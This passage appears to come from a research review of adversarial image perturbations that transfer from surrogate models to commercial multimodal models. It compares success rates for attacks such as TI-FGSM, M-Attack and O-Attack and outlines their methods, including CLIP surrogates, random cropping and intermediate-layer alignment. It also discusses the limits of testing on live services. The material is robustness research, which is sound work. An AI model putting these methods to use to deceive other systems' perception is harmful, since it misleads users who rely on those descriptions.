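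| Model | Yes/no, without | Yes/no, with both | Open, without | Open, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 84.8 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 68.4 |

Adding the blur and input diversity together helped by 2 or 3 points on Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 and by about 10 on GPT-4o. The gain on GPT-4o appeared for all five attacks and both questions, so it is less likely to be due to chance, though every comparison used the same 100 photographs. Either technique or both could have produced it. Input diversity may well account for much of the gain, because it helps on most undefended laboratory models without any blur.

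The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model did. Qwen2-VL was far easier to fool than Claude 3.5 when judged by the yes/no question, but the two were equally easy to fool when judged by the open question. The results do not include unaltered photographs, so they don't show how often a model would count as fooled without an attack. This could happen because ImageNet labels can be as specific as a breed of dog, and a model that answers "dog" might be marked wrong. Claude 3.5 also judged its own answers.

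The five attacks ranked in the same order as in the laboratory, except that SIA and BSR, which were close together, swapped places. With 100 images, most gaps between neighbouring attacks are too small to be reliable individually.

Tests on newer commercial models usually have the more ambitious goal of making the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. The surrogates are often CLIP models, public networks that learned to represent an image and its caption in similar ways. The attacker changes the original image so that its representation becomes more like the chosen picture's. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three such attacks on ten commercial models, using the same three CLIP surrogates. Their own attack, O-Attack, succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack. On GPT-5.4,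 O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time and M-Attack 29.1%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them.

These attacks do not blur the gradient. M-Attack and its successors crop the image at random and resize the crop, which moves and enlarges the picture and so resembles real shifts more than blurring does. Of the methods Nie and colleagues review, FRA-Attack is probably the closest to the blur, because it constrains the surrogate's gradients by spatial frequency. Its results would still be weak evidence about TI-FGSM, since it optimizes a different objective on different surrogates.

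Success rates on commercial models also go out of date quickly. The 2025 paper on M-Attack, cited in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), reports a success rate above 90% in its title, for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A year later the same method averaged 36.2% in Nie and colleagues' test. Better models may explain some of the drop, but different images or scoring could also produce a large difference.

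*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples of transferred images misleading the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. In another, they described elephants when the original picture showed a pizza. These are selected examples and don't provide a success rate, but they show that such perturbations can survive a consumer product's processing.

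### Why success on a service is hard to explain

Tests on live systems include every step between the upload and the answer, which is their main advantage over laboratory tests. However, they cannot identify causes, because researchers cannot switch off individual steps. When a perturbation fails, the service may have removed it by resizing the image, or the model may have been robust to it.

Nie and colleagues compared the internal representations of CLIP models with those of two open-weight multimodal models, and found that some layers shortly before the last were more alike than the last layers were. They built O-Attack to exploit these layers, and it transferred well to commercial models. Their explanation, that this similarity helps the attack transfer, may also hold for commercial models, but nobody outside the companies can measure the similarity in GPT-5.4.

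A provider can also replace the model at any time. If researchers test MI-FGSM one month and TIM the next, any difference in the results may be due to a change in the model rather than the attacks.

Every reply also gives the researcher information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classify black-box attacks partly by how much each reply reveals. A list of labels with confidence scores reveals more than a single label. A researcher who sends many versions of an attack to a service and reports the best one has used this feedback, so the result overstates what an attacker without queries could achieve. To measure pure transfer, researchers have to fix the images and settings before they see any replies.

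A direct test of the blur would need only a few sets of images, made from photographs the service already labels correctly. It would mainly compare MI-FGSM with TI-MI-FGSM, and include a third attack that shifts the image instead of blurring the gradient. Two sets with random noise under the same perturbation limit, one fine-grained and one blurred into patches, would show how many errors come from damage to the picture. The researchers would send all the sets in shuffled order over the same few days, so that an update to the service affected them equally. If the blurred noise caused nearly as many errors as TI-MI-FGSM, the surrogate's gradients would contribute little to the attack's success on that service.
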